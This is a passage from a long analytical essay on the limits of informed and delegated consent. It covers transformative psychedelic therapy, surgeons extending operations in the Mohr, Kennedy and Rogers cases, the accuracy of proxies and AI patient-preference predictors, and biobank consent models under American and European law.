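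Longer forms can reduce understanding. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* describes patients who rarely read or understand consent forms, which put pages about billing and security before the proposed treatment. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* reports that most internet users do not read the terms of new apps. Dougherty holds people responsible for skipping terms only if the terms are a reasonable length, and many are not.

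Open-ended tasks pose a further problem because the agent cannot disclose steps it has not yet chosen. It can still say what kinds of steps it might take and which would be hard to reverse.

### Ignorance that no disclosure can cure

When a person consents, some facts are not available to anyone. The main example in recent medical ethics is psychedelic-assisted therapy, which combines a drug such as psilocybin with psychotherapy. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it and also changes what she values. Jacobs, in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (2023), argues that psychedelic therapy can be transformative in this sense. A patient cannot judge whether the outcome will suit her values if the treatment may change them. Jacobs concludes that she cannot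 give informed consent to the transformative part of the treatment, and that agreeing to it always involves "a significant leap of faith".

Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, replies that patients often know enough, because they know that they want to escape their present condition and that the therapy is an effective way to do so.

Villiger has also defended the broader claim that incurable ignorance does not prevent informed consent to treatment. One argument is that people can partly imagine experiences they have not had. Some people who want a healthy leg amputated, for example, tie it up to find out what life without it would be like. In a study of 21 people who had such amputations, participants were very happy with their bodies afterwards. Another argument is that a doctor cannot have a duty to disclose what nobody knows, although she can and should tell the patient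 that some effects are unforeseeable. Villiger adds that withholding these treatments for lack of informed consent would take a choice away from patients in the name of their autonomy.

Patients' satisfaction is weaker evidence than it looks. As Villiger acknowledges, they may be glad they had a treatment only because it changed their values. The argument therefore rests mainly on the patient's knowledge that she is choosing something partly unforeseeable. This resembles Dougherty's idea of accepting a risk one does not fully understand, but Dougherty's patient knew roughly how bad the side effects could be. The risk of coming to value different things is much harder to estimate.

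Replies to the broader argument included Fyfe and Lanphier (2025), *Autonomy Under Ignorance*, and a commentary by Janhonen, Kähönen and Räsänen (2025), *Informed Consent and Transformative Experiences in Psychedelic Therapy*. Caporuscio (2026), in *The trip is not the transformation*, questions whether the session itself transforms the patient, as the whole debate assumes. In Caporuscio's view, lasting change comes from many small decisions the patient makes afterwards with a clear head. The person who signed the form is still the one making those decisions, so her consent can still count.

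This defence does not extend easily to delegation. Caporuscio's patient can accept or resist each change as it comes, but a principal who delegates an open-ended task hands many later decisions to someone else. Her original consent has to justify more, unless she keeps some of those decisions.

### Services that change after consent

Etye Steinberg applies the problem to AI services in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024). Some AI systems can change how they operate over time, so a user who accepts the terms today cannot know what she is agreeing to for the future. Steinberg calls this "radical ignorance" and concludes that informed consent to such systems is impossible. But people do seem able to consent in some other settings where they are radically ignorant. Steinberg explains this by arguing that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed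 under certain "institutional, autonomy-protecting conditions".

Unlike the therapy patient, who cannot imagine the effects of an existing treatment, the user is ignorant because the service has not yet changed. The provider could tell her about the change when it happens and ask for her consent again. Hugging Face's *Can AI Be Consentful?* similarly proposes permissions that people revisit as an AI system's capabilities develop. It also warns that users may have no meaningful way to withdraw consent.

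An institution can protect a person's choice or replace it, depending on the safeguard it uses. Pozen and Levinson (2026), writing about law, distinguish strategies that strengthen consent from those that accommodate its failure. Notice of a change and a right to leave without penalty strengthen consent because they let the person decide again when she knows more.

Millum and Bromwich discuss the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan's proposal for clinical trials in which reliable independent judges have found the balance of risk and direct benefit favourable. In such a trial, Sreenivasan sees no reason to treat an ignorant decision to take part differently from an ignorant decision to stay out. Independent review protects participants from trials with an unfavourable balance, but it replaces their judgement with the reviewers'. Bioethics Today observes that many decisions in medicine rest on patients'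 welfare and on justice, not on respect for patients' autonomy.

The difference matters when a person has unusual objections. Dougherty mentions a research participant who wants no connection with tobacco companies. A committee's finding that a tobacco-funded study is safe does not protect her choice, but a rule requiring researchers to name their funders would. Review can still support choice by removing the most dangerous options, much as drug regulation lets people buy medicines without studying chemistry. But people must still have options, and Data & Society finds that unregulated consumer apps offer almost no meaningful way to opt out. If Steinberg's conditions must protect autonomy, safety checks on a service that users cannot realistically leave would not satisfy them.

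### What Ana would need to know

Under the strict view, Ana would have to understand each act before her agent took it, so her consent could not be open-ended. The other accounts require less of her, and they differ on what matters for valid consent.

Villiger's argument depends on the person understanding the **purpose** of what she consents to, since a patient who cannot foresee a treatment's effects can still know what she wants from it. Dougherty normally includes an act's purpose among the things a person should understand. For Millum and Bromwich, Ana needs to understand the purpose only because "organise my move" defines her permission by it.

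Millum and Bromwich put the most weight on understanding the limits of the consent, because Ana and her agent must share an idea of which kinds of step she is permitting. Manson and O'Neill's emphasis on limited permission also makes these limits important. On Taylor's account, she also needs to know about any feature of a step that would have made her refuse it. She cannot check steps that nobody has chosen yet, but she can tell the agent which features she already knows would make her refuse.

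**The worst plausible outcome.** Dougherty's account requires Ana to know roughly how likely and how serious the main risks are. She may believe she can lose at most £4,000, but a twelve-month lease at €1,100 a month would commit her to €13,200. If she did not realise the agent could sign such a lease, she has misjudged the size of the risk, not just its details. Millum and Bromwich do not require her to understand this risk, but they would not let the agent rely on her consent if it knowingly kept the risk from her.

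Millum and Bromwich hold that a person's consent is valid only if she knows how to refuse it at the outset. Knowing how to withdraw it later matters most when nobody can tell her in advance what she will be consenting to, because only her later decisions can take account of what she has learned. She cannot withdraw consent to a transfer of property once the transfer is complete, so she needs to know which steps she could not undo, such as giving away a piano, as well as how to call off the rest.

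## What may a surgeon or a proxy do that the patient did not approve beforehand?

An agent who can reach the principal can ask her before doing something she might not want, but a surgeon cannot ask a patient who is under anaesthetic. He may discover what is wrong with her only after she is unconscious, and then has to judge whether her consent to one operation covers another. Some patients lose the ability to decide for much longer, and a proxy makes their medical decisions. The proxy may be someone the patient chose or a relative designated by law.

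### The other ear

In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled on a skilful operation that the patient had not asked for. Mohr had gone to Williams, an ear specialist, about her right ear. He found a polyp and what appeared to be diseased bone, and she agreed to let him remove them. He had been unable to examine her left ear fully, and she believed it was healthy. Once she was unconscious, he examined it again and found it in worse condition than the right, which was less diseased than he had expected. He operated on the left ear instead. Mohr sued him for assault and battery, saying the operation had greatly impaired her hearing.

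The jury awarded Mohr $14,322.50. The trial judge ordered a new trial because the sum was excessive, and the Supreme Court upheld that order but refused to end the case in Williams's favour. It reasoned that a patient who weighs the risks of a particular operation and agrees to it in effect makes a contract, which authorises the surgeon to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". If Mohr had not consented and nothing else justified the operation, it was a battery, even if Williams was careful and meant well. His good faith and any benefit to her could affect only the damages.

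Williams also relied on Mohr's family doctor, who had attended the operation, confirmed the diagnosis and raised no objection. The Minnesota Supreme Court answered that Mohr had asked him there to calm her nerves, and nothing showed he had authority to agree to a different operation. It left the question of her consent to a jury. When the case returned, the court said in *Mohr v. Williams* (1906) that the evidence had not conclusively shown that she consented.

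The 1905 opinion allowed a surgeon to go beyond what the patient had expressly approved if he found an unexpected condition during an authorised operation and leaving it would endanger her life or health. Mohr's left ear did not qualify, because Williams found the disease through a separate examination, after deciding that the planned operation was unnecessary, and it was not clear that the ear needed immediate surgery.

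### Cysts found during an appendectomy

In *Kennedy v. Parrott* (1956), the Supreme Court of North Carolina gave surgeons more freedom to act without prior approval. Phoebe Kennedy had agreed to have her appendix out. Her surgeon, Parrott, found enlarged cysts, slightly less than an inch across, on her ovaries and punctured them. She later developed phlebitis, an inflammation of a vein, in her leg and sued him for negligence. On appeal, she also argued that he had performed an operation she had not authorised. The court rejected both claims.

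The court thought that the conditions that produced the old rule against extending an operation no longer existed. Surgeons used to perform even major operations in the patient's home, usually while she was conscious, and if she fainted her family was generally close by. Anaesthesia made it impossible to ask her and delayed the full diagnosis of an internal illness until after the incision. The court quoted an earlier decision, *Bennan v. Parsonnet*, which held that the law should give an unconscious patient a representative if she has not appointed one. The surgeon was the obvious candidate because she had chosen him and he had the necessary skill.

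The North Carolina judges also doubted that a patient's agreement with her doctor is much like an ordinary contract, because patients rarely specify what the doctor is to do. They concluded that consent to a major internal operation is general unless proven otherwise. The surgeon may therefore treat any diseased condition in the area of the original incision if sound professional judgement requires it, but only while the patient cannot consent and nobody with authority to consent for her is immediately available.

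Parrott met these conditions. Expert witnesses said they too would have punctured the cysts, which could have grown large enough to hold several quarts of fluid. To get permission, he would have had to leave Kennedy unconscious on the table while he looked for someone to ask, or close the incision and ask her after she woke.

The purpose an extension must serve is less clear. Puncturing a cyst does not help treat the appendix, so the court must have had in mind a wider purpose, such as restoring the patient to good health. Almost any beneficial operation would serve that purpose, so the limit to the area of the incision matters. Yet the court also summed up its rule as allowing a surgeon to do what "good surgery demands", without mentioning the incision.

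The narrower version fits the evidential account of consent fairly well. A patient who knows that the diagnosis is provisional, and sets no limits, gives some evidence that she wants her surgeon to treat minor problems he finds during the operation. Few people would choose a second operation just to be asked about a small cyst. This evidence is much weaker when patients would disagree about whether to have the extra surgery. Without it, "good surgery" would permit an act simply because it was useful to the patient, which none of the three accounts of consent allows.

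### The emergency exception

Surgeons may also act without consent in an emergency, but for a different reason. An accident victim who arrives unconscious has agreed to nothing, so the scope of her consent cannot explain why doctors may treat her. The Minnesota court called her consent "implied", which makes the two reasons harder to distinguish. Emergency treatment requires an urgent threat to the patient's life or health. The North Carolina rule requires an earlier consent to surgery but no urgency. Kennedy's cysts, for example, were only potentially dangerous.

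Current British guidance recognises only the emergency exception. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, says in *Decision making and consent* (2020) that they "must not exceed the scope of a patient's consent, except in an emergency". If they cannot find out an unconscious patient's wishes, they may give treatment that is immediately necessary to save her life or prevent a serious deterioration. If there are several such treatments, they should choose the one that least restricts her rights and future choices. Once she has recovered enough to understand, they must tell her what they did and why. A surgeon following this guidance could puncture cysts like Kennedy's only if the patient's consent already covered it.

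### Forms that approve whatever the doctor thinks necessary

Hospitals could try to avoid these disputes by asking every patient to sign a form approving all necessary treatment. The Louisiana Court of Appeal's *Rogers v. Lumbermens Mutual Casualty Company* (1960) shows that such a form may achieve little. Dolly Rogers first consulted the surgeon, Mason, because she had been trying for years to have a child. When she later went into hospital to have her appendix removed, Mason also removed her uterus, ovaries and fallopian tubes.

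On admission Rogers had signed a printed form authorising whatever treatment the doctors found necessary "to perform this operation", but the form did not name the operation. The court called it "so ambiguous as to be almost completely worthless" and found that she had consented only to the removal of her appendix. Mason admitted that there was no emergency and that he had removed the organs as a precaution. The judges did not doubt his good faith or criticise his medical judgement, but they awarded Rogers $3,500 and her husband $300.

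Rogers would probably have won under the North Carolina rule as well. The organs lay in the area of the incision, and Mason thought their removal was good surgical practice. But Rogers's efforts to conceive were strong evidence that she had not given a general consent, and the court thought Mason could easily have asked her husband, who was on the floor below throughout the operation. The court seems not to have considered why a husband should be able to permit the removal of his wife's uterus when she had never discussed it.

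In a later Louisiana case, a surgeon did have permission for exploratory surgery to preserve the patient's reproductive organs, but he removed them. According to LexPlug's summary of *Karl J. Pizzalotto, MD, Ltd. v. Wilson*, the majority held that this was a battery because the patient had never agreed to such a different operation, which defeated the goal of the one she had authorised. Her general consent form was too ambiguous to cover a major procedure that nobody had discussed with her. She might have needed more surgery before leaving hospital, but there was no evidence that she needed it immediately. One judge dissented, considering the surgeon's actions justified.

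These cases make the idea of a shared purpose more specific than the North Carolina opinion did. A surgeon may extend an operation beyond its immediate aim, as in puncturing the cysts, but may not defeat an aim that the surgeon knows the patient has. The cases do not rule out a form that authorises unlisted acts. A form that named the operation and its likely extensions would be much better evidence of what the patient had accepted.

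### Agreeing on likely findings beforehand

The GMC expects doctors to have that conversation before treatment starts, and considers it especially important if they may have a chance to carry out another procedure while the patient cannot make decisions, or if a particular complication would leave more than one way to proceed. Treatment in stages, or by several professionals, also needs clear agreement about scope. Williams might have told Mohr that he had not seen her left ear properly and asked what she would want if it proved worse than the right. Mason might have asked Rogers about her ovaries.

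The surgeon still has to foresee the question, but he does not need to list everything he might find. He knows from experience which findings are likely and which of those would give the patient a real choice. The GMC also tells doctors to explore a patient's values, fears and priorities, which can guide them when they find something that neither they nor the patient expected. They should keep a record of any discussion about future care where the rest of the team can find it. They should also talk to the patient again just before treatment, since the options or the patient's wishes may have changed, and filling in a form does not replace either discussion.

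If an adult patient in Britain is able to decide for herself but asks her doctor or a relative to choose for her, the doctor should explain that nobody else can make the decision. She may decline the details, but she normally needs to know such things as whether the procedure is invasive and whether it carries a risk of serious harm. If she refuses even this, the doctor has to judge whether her consent is valid, which is more likely for a well-established treatment.

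### Deciding as the patient would have decided

People can prepare for a longer loss of capacity by writing an advance directive, which states what treatment they would accept or refuse. Like any list, a directive can fail to cover what happens. Pulse Today, a magazine for British doctors, describes a man whose statement refusing further surgery was too general to apply to his later circumstances. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) points out that many people never write a directive, and that even a very detailed one cannot give clear instructions for every clinical situation.

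A proxy can respond to the situation as it arises. In most American states, the law directs proxies to use substituted judgement, which means making the decision the patient would have made if she were able. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen in these circumstances and a moral claim that the right decision is the one that matches the answer.

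The main alternative is the best interests standard, which asks what would most promote the patient's overall well-being. This can conflict with substituted judgement. Suppose a man has always said he would refuse a ventilator, but doctors expect him to recover well after a week on one. Substituted judgement probably favours refusal, while his best interests may favour treatment. The scoping review *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that the patient's preferences matter under both standards, so the difference is smaller than it first appears. British doctors treating a patient without capacity must choose what is of overall benefit to her, and should consult the people close to her.

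It is possible to know what someone would have chosen without having her consent. In Dougherty's example, a joyrider takes a car without permission, even though the owner would happily have lent it. A patient who appoints her sister as proxy has consented to her sister deciding for her. If she appointed nobody, the case for letting her next of kin decide has to rest on something other than consent, such as their knowledge of her wishes.

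### How well do proxies predict?

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 studies of how well proxies predict patients' choices, covering 2,595 patient-proxy pairs. The studies used 151 hypothetical scenarios. Patients said which treatments they would want, and proxies independently predicted their answers. The proxies were right 68% of the time. Proxies chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and proxies who had already discussed treatment preferences with the patient did no better than those who had not.

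The patients in these studies were imagining a future illness, because nobody can ask a patient in a coma what she wants. More than 90% of the scenarios concerned treatment to save or sustain life, so the figure is weak evidence about everyday medical choices. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that real proxies do worse, since grief and stress make it harder to understand the medical facts. They add that several studies found doctors even less accurate than proxies. This is a reason not to treat the surgeon as an unconscious patient's natural representative, at least when the choice depends more on the patient's values than on surgical skill.

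A success rate of 68% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often patients agree with one another. In a study of stroke treatment, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their proxies chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment for the patient. The proxies were right in 96% of cases. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. Only one of the five patients who would have refused the drug had a proxy who predicted the refusal.

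The study therefore also reported kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance alone would produce. Across its four scenarios, the proxies' overall accuracy was 76.5%, but kappa ranged from −0.02 to just 0.18. Proxies can look accurate because most people want the same thing, while misjudging the patients with unusual wishes, who have the most to gain from a proxy who knows them.

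*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviewed studies with scenarios of cognitive impairment and found that agreement between proxies and patients ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. Two small studies in the review suggest that discussing the patient's wishes may help proxies after all. One, with 50 pairs, linked earlier discussion to an average 29% increase in accuracy. In the other, with 60 pairs, proxies did better after listening to the patient discuss her values with a member of the research team.

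Talking with the patient may sometimes make proxies more confident without making them more accurate, and a proxy who is confident but mistaken has no reason to ask anyone else. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites earlier research suggesting that the only apparent effect of such discussions is that fewer proxies say they do not know. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study of African-American dialysis patients in which only 35% of patient-proxy pairs agreed about the goals of end-of-life care, and agreement had little to do with how confident the proxies were.

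In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, proxies believed that they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put aside their own, and some mistakes may have come from different attitudes to risk. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, so even a patient's own earlier answer can be a poor guide to what she would want now.

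### Predicting preferences by computer

If knowing the patient helps so little, a statistical rule might do as well. Shalowitz and colleagues tried a very simple one in 2007. It predicted that any patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and proxies 78.4%. (These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why the proxies beat their usual 68%.)

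The rule used no information about any individual, so proxies' personal knowledge gave them no advantage on average. But the rule and the proxies can be equally accurate on average and still be wrong about different patients. Where the rule follows the majority, it is wrong about everyone in the minority, while a proxy may know that her brother belongs to that minority.

Later proposals use more information about the patient. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the "patient preference predictor" to a formal proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014, based on large surveys of what people with different characteristics want. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first version built with machine learning. The researchers trained three models on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. One used demographic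 facts, another added the kind of information found in health records, and the third drew on richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted whether a person would want resuscitation after cardiac arrest more accurately than that person's partner did, but even the best was right only 70.6% of the time, and the result concerns only this one decision.

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose training a language model on a patient's own writings and records to predict her preferences, since a prediction from age or religion may have nothing to do with her reasons. The National University of Singapore's medical school reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. The result is promising, but it is easier to make predictions for people who can still correct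 them than for a patient who cannot.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects that if the patient's messages or records show what she wanted, her family and doctors can read them directly and with more context, and that if they do not, such a model has nothing relevant to learn from. This overlooks that a model might find a pattern across thousands of messages that no relative would have time to read. But the objection does suggest that a prediction should come with the passages that support it, so that people who knew the patient can check them.

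*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often contain too little about the preferences of marginalised patients. A predictor that relies on these records may be least reliable for those patients.

### What does "decide as I would" permit?

Suppose a patient appoints her sister as proxy and tells her to "decide as I would". It is more natural to read this as permission for the sister to decide, with an instruction to aim at what the patient would want, than as permission only for decisions that match the patient's wishes. If the sister honestly tries to follow the instruction but approves a treatment the patient would have refused, she has still acted within her authority. She would exceed it if she ignored the patient's known wishes. On the narrower reading, the mistaken treatment would lack permission, a large share of other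 proxy decisions might also be unauthorised, and no one could tell which.

On this reading, poor accuracy gives the patient a reason to hesitate before appointing a proxy, but a doctor may still rely on the appointment. Poor accuracy does more to weaken the authority of next of kin whom the patient never chose. The review *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* concludes that its data undermine the claim that proxies should decide because they can predict what patients want. Their authority may have other grounds, including respect for the family and patients' own wishes about who should decide.

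Proxies themselves care who decides. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced proxies supported using predictors, but a major theme was that proxies should control how decisions are made. The other five would not use one because they decided according to the patient's best interests. A patient who told such a proxy to "decide as I would" might get something quite different from what she asked for. HealthDay reports a review of 40 studies in which the emotional effects of deciding often lasted months or years. Letting a computer decide would relieve proxies of that burden, but it would also set aside the patient's choice of a person, if she had made one.

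A patient can make appointing a proxy safer by naming the outcomes she would refuse. Rogers's surgeon did not need to predict her views on every possible operation to know that she wanted to be able to have a child. A clear refusal limits what the proxy may do without requiring the proxy to imagine the patient's whole way of thinking. It has to be specific enough for the proxy to recognise when it applies, and the patient should review it if her health or values change.

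## When can people agree to unplanned future uses of their tissue and data?

Unlike a surgeon who finds something unexpected while a patient is unconscious, a biobank can usually reach its donors, at least for some years. But it may have hundreds of thousands of donors and a steady stream of new studies, so biobanks look for ways to ask once, or only occasionally, for permission that covers many later uses.

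Before biobanks, researchers normally asked participants for consent immediately before each study. Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019) argue in *Broad consent for biobanks is best* that this practice does not suit biobanks, because a biobank may supply samples to dozens or even hundreds of projects a year, may keep them for decades, and recruits donors before anyone has planned most of the research. Asking every donor about every project would be expensive. It could also bias the results, because some donors would not reply, and donors might start agreeing out of habit.

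The risks are different too. In a drug trial, the main danger is physical and depends on the particular study. Once a biobank has a donor's blood, she faces almost no further physical risk, but her personal information could leak, or researchers could use her sample for something she objects to. Mikkelsen and colleagues point out that the risk of a leak depends mostly on how well the biobank is run, which she could not learn from a description of any single study.

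Researchers did not always think they needed permission to reuse tissue. According to *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* (Barnes, Aboy and colleagues, 2024), in the late twentieth century they often regarded a stored sample as merely an object associated with a disease. Large genome projects and commercial interest changed this view, and by the mid-2000s most people in the field accepted that research on stored samples required informed consent.

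### Six ways of asking

| Model | What the donor agrees to | Who decides on a later study | When the biobank asks her again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | One described study | The donor, once an ethics committee has approved it | Before every new study |
| Tiered | The categories she selects, such as cancer research | The biobank or a committee, within her categories | Only for studies outside her categories, if at all |
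| Broad | Any study within stated aims and limits | The biobank or a committee | Only for studies outside those limits, if at all |
| Blanket | Any future research | The researchers, or a committee if there is one | Never |
| Dynamic | Whatever she selects on an online platform, where she can change her mind | The donor or a committee, depending on her settings | As often as her settings require |
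| Meta | A way of being asked for each category of research or data | The donor for some categories, a committee for others | Before studies in the categories she wants to decide herself |

Tiered consent lets a donor choose which kinds of research may use her sample, while meta consent lets her choose how the biobank should ask her about each kind. Under meta consent, she might want to decide separately on each study with military applications but give a single broad consent to all publicly funded health research. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who proposed meta consent, would have people make these choices when they reach adulthood and receive reminders every few years to review them.

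Authors also classify the models differently. Wiertz and Boldt (2022), in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, consider dynamic consent a communication platform for obtaining specific or broad consent, not a separate kind of consent. They also find no agreed line between broad consent and unrestricted "general" consent. Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, treat meta consent as a version of dynamic consent.

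Models that offer donors more choice depend on categories that stay clear over time. Ploug and Holm suggested separating public from private research, but Mikkelsen and colleagues object that much research in public institutions now has private partners. They also imagine a donor who agrees to cancer research, assuming it will not involve cloning human tissue. If cloning later becomes a standard technique in cancer research, the biobank will probably use her sample for cloning, because it recorded the category she chose but not her reason.

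### What withdrawal can undo

Donors can normally withdraw under any of these models. The biobank can then destroy what is left of a donor's sample and stop giving out her data, but it cannot take back published findings. If it has removed her name and other identifiers, it may also be unable to tell which sample is hers. Sheehan and colleagues distinguish complete withdrawal from withdrawal that applies only to future uses, and they would let the biobank decide in advance which to offer.

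A donor who gave broad consent may also have to withdraw from the biobank altogether to avoid a single study, unless it lets her opt out of individual projects. To object at all, she has to remember that she is a donor. Mikkelsen and colleagues consider this a particular weakness of broad consent, because a biobank that never needs to ask for her consent again may never write to her.

### What American law requires

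The Common Rule is the set of American regulations that protects people who take part in federally supported research. Officials first published it in 1991 and revised it substantially in 2017. Before the revision, when a donor's original consent did not cover a new study, researchers had to find the donor and ask her, remove the identifiers from her sample, or persuade an institutional review board (the American name for a research ethics committee) to waive the need for consent (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)*, 2026).

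The revised rule added broad consent as an option for storing and reusing identifiable samples and data. Section 46.116(d) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lists what researchers must tell a donor when they ask for it:

- the foreseeable risks and expected benefits, how far her records will stay confidential, and that she may refuse or stop without penalty;
- the general types of research, in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect her consent to permit the studies that follow;
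- which information or samples researchers might use, whether the biobank might share them, and what kinds of institution might receive them;
- how long storage and use may last, even if the answer is indefinitely;
- that she will not learn the details of particular studies and might have refused some of them, unless the researchers plan to give her those details;
- that she may not receive results relevant to her health, unless the researchers will always disclose them;
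- whom to contact with questions or after a research-related harm.

Where relevant, they must also mention possible commercial profit and whole genome sequencing.

The warning that the donor might have refused some of the studies is unusual on a consent form. She still won't know what will happen, but the warning makes her less likely to believe that she does, a mistake Keren and Lev consider worse than ignorance.

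A researcher who relies on broad consent needs only a limited review. The board checks that the study falls within the scope of the consent and adequately protects privacy. The research plan cannot include returning individual results to donors.

If a donor refuses broad consent, the board may not later waive the need for her consent to the storage or reuse of her identifiable material. This protects her refusal, but it also gives institutions a reason not to ask, because the board can still waive consent for a donor who has never refused. The rule also has a larger gap, because it does not cover research on samples or data that researchers cannot readily trace to a donor. A genome sequence without a name or address counts as non-identifiable. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI is making such material easier to re-identify, and that regulators must re-examine the definition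 of "identifiable" every four years.

The requirements for broad consent have not changed recently. In October 2024 the government amended the parts of the regulations that deal with pregnant women, prisoners and children to match the revised rule, according to *2024 Announcements & News Releases* (2024) from the US health department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP). In May 2026 the office's website listed no open consultations.

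### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to the use of personal data to be specific, which seems to rule out broad consent. But Recital 33, an explanatory passage that precedes the binding articles, says that scientists often cannot fully identify the purpose of their research when they collect data, so people should be able to consent to "certain areas of scientific research" if the research meets recognised ethical standards. It adds that people should be able to limit their consent to some of those areas, which resembles tiered consent.

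Wiertz and Boldt report that scholars disagree about whether broad consent, as biobanks usually practise it, satisfies the GDPR. Some think the regulation requires something narrower, such as dynamic consent. Even before the GDPR took effect in 2018, legal scholars had argued that broad consent did not meet the legal norms of some jurisdictions, according to The Scientist's *Biobanking Has a Consent Dilemma*. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that would, among other changes, define scientific research.

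A biobank can also avoid the dispute by relying on another legal basis, such as the public interest, as UK Biobank does. Wiertz and Boldt warn that if the biobank then stops asking donors for consent, donors lose the chance to compare the research with their own values and adopt its purposes as their own. Even when a biobank does rely on consent, the GDPR limits the effect of withdrawing it. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, and the right to have data erased does not apply where erasure would seriously impair research.

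### Can someone give informed consent to a process?

Critics of broad consent deny that it is informed. Vilhjálmur Árnason, writing in 2004 about a planned national health database in Iceland, argued that the more general a consent is, the less informed it becomes. Björn Hofmann, as cited by Mikkelsen and colleagues, objects that informed consent requires knowing how researchers will use the samples, which donors don't know when they enrol.

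Mark Sheehan replies that these critics have misidentified what the donor is choosing. Someone who asks a friend to order for her in a restaurant makes an ordinary, acceptable choice without knowing what she will eat. To make it well, she needs to know how her friend will choose and what the friend will aim for, but she doesn't need to know what is on the menu. Sheehan and colleagues argue that a donor who gives broad consent likewise lets a governed process make later decisions for her. They call it a fallacy to assume that only specific consent can be fully informed.

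This answers the claim that consent without details is always uninformed, and it fits Manson's view that all consent is broad to some degree. However, a friend usually knows what the diner likes and chooses for one person, while a committee chooses for thousands of donors with conflicting values and has met few of them. The committee also differs from a proxy whom a patient tells to "decide as I would", because it follows the biobank's purpose rather than the donor's views. A donor who would refuse military research therefore still needs to know whether that purpose excludes it.

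Donors can give informed consent to a process only if they learn about it, and many consent forms hardly describe it. *Obtaining informed consent for genomics research in Africa* examined the documents of 13 projects in H3Africa, a consortium for genetic research in Africa. Six of the projects did not mention the consortium in their consent forms, and none referred to its policy framework. The omission is understandable because most had written their forms before the framework existed, but their donors could hardly have consented to governance under it.

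Sheehan and colleagues also argue that researchers and their governing bodies should design the offer, including how much choice donors get, and donors should decide whether to accept it. Customers in a sandwich shop choose their own fillings because the shop exists to satisfy their tastes. Airline passengers choose whether to fly but cannot redirect the plane after it leaves the gate, and volunteers on an overseas aid programme cannot redesign it, because other people depend on it. They think medical research is more like the aid programme, because future patients would suffer if donors kept changing the terms.

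The argument shows that donors have no general right to design the research, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they should have no say over how researchers use the donors' samples. An airline passenger knows where the plane is going, whereas a donor may find that the biobank has changed direction since she joined. Sheehan and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that researchers keep donors informed and ask them again in special circumstances, such as a change in who may use the data. They leave the governing body to recognise those circumstances.

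They also argue against dynamic consent on the grounds that its supporters include broad consent among the options and so must think it ethically equal to specific consent. But including it implies only that a donor may choose broad consent. Someone could consistently think that a donor may leave the decisions to others and that the biobank should let her make them herself if she prefers.

### Broad consent that is also "deep"

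Mikkelsen and colleagues defend broad consent but think that it needs additions. They judge each model by three criteria:

- **Information:** donors should learn the relevant risks before joining, especially the risk that personal information will leak.
- **Value:** donors should be able to assess whether the research fits their values and make decisions on that basis.
- **Duration:** donors should have protection for as long as they take part, with real opportunities to reconsider and withdraw.

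They find that ordinary broad consent meets the information criterion well. The biobank can describe its security and rules when the donor enrols, and because it asks for consent only once, it can explain them face to face. They think dynamic consent does worse because people fill in online forms at home, where a relative may be pressuring them.

Wiertz and Boldt object that this reasoning treats self-determination mainly as a way to avoid harm. Donors may also want to decide which research to support, even if all of it is safe. The value criterion covers this interest, but Mikkelsen and colleagues admit that ordinary broad consent does not satisfy it. Such consent also fails the duration criterion.

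They propose two additions. First, someone should check whether the donors' consent covers each new study, separately from reviewing the study's scientific merit or safety. This requires the consent form to state the biobank's core values and any research it excludes. Second, the biobank should report regularly to its donors, perhaps once a year, on recent findings, newly approved studies and future plans. The form would make consent conditional on these reports, so a biobank that stopped sending them would lose its permission.

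The reports let donors object without requiring them to make repeated decisions, but they may come too late. If a biobank reports every January, a study it approves in February could be finished before donors hear of it. Mikkelsen and colleagues also accept that some donors will still contribute unwittingly to research they oppose, and that strict limits will sometimes block valuable research that donors would have approved if asked. Biobanks could reduce unwitting contributions by announcing sensitive studies before they begin.

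Official support for informing participants is growing, though for a narrower purpose. In August 2026, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026) issued a draft policy on sharing summary results with clinical research participants. Participants can learn from these results what their contribution achieved, but the results come too late to help them decide whether to contribute.

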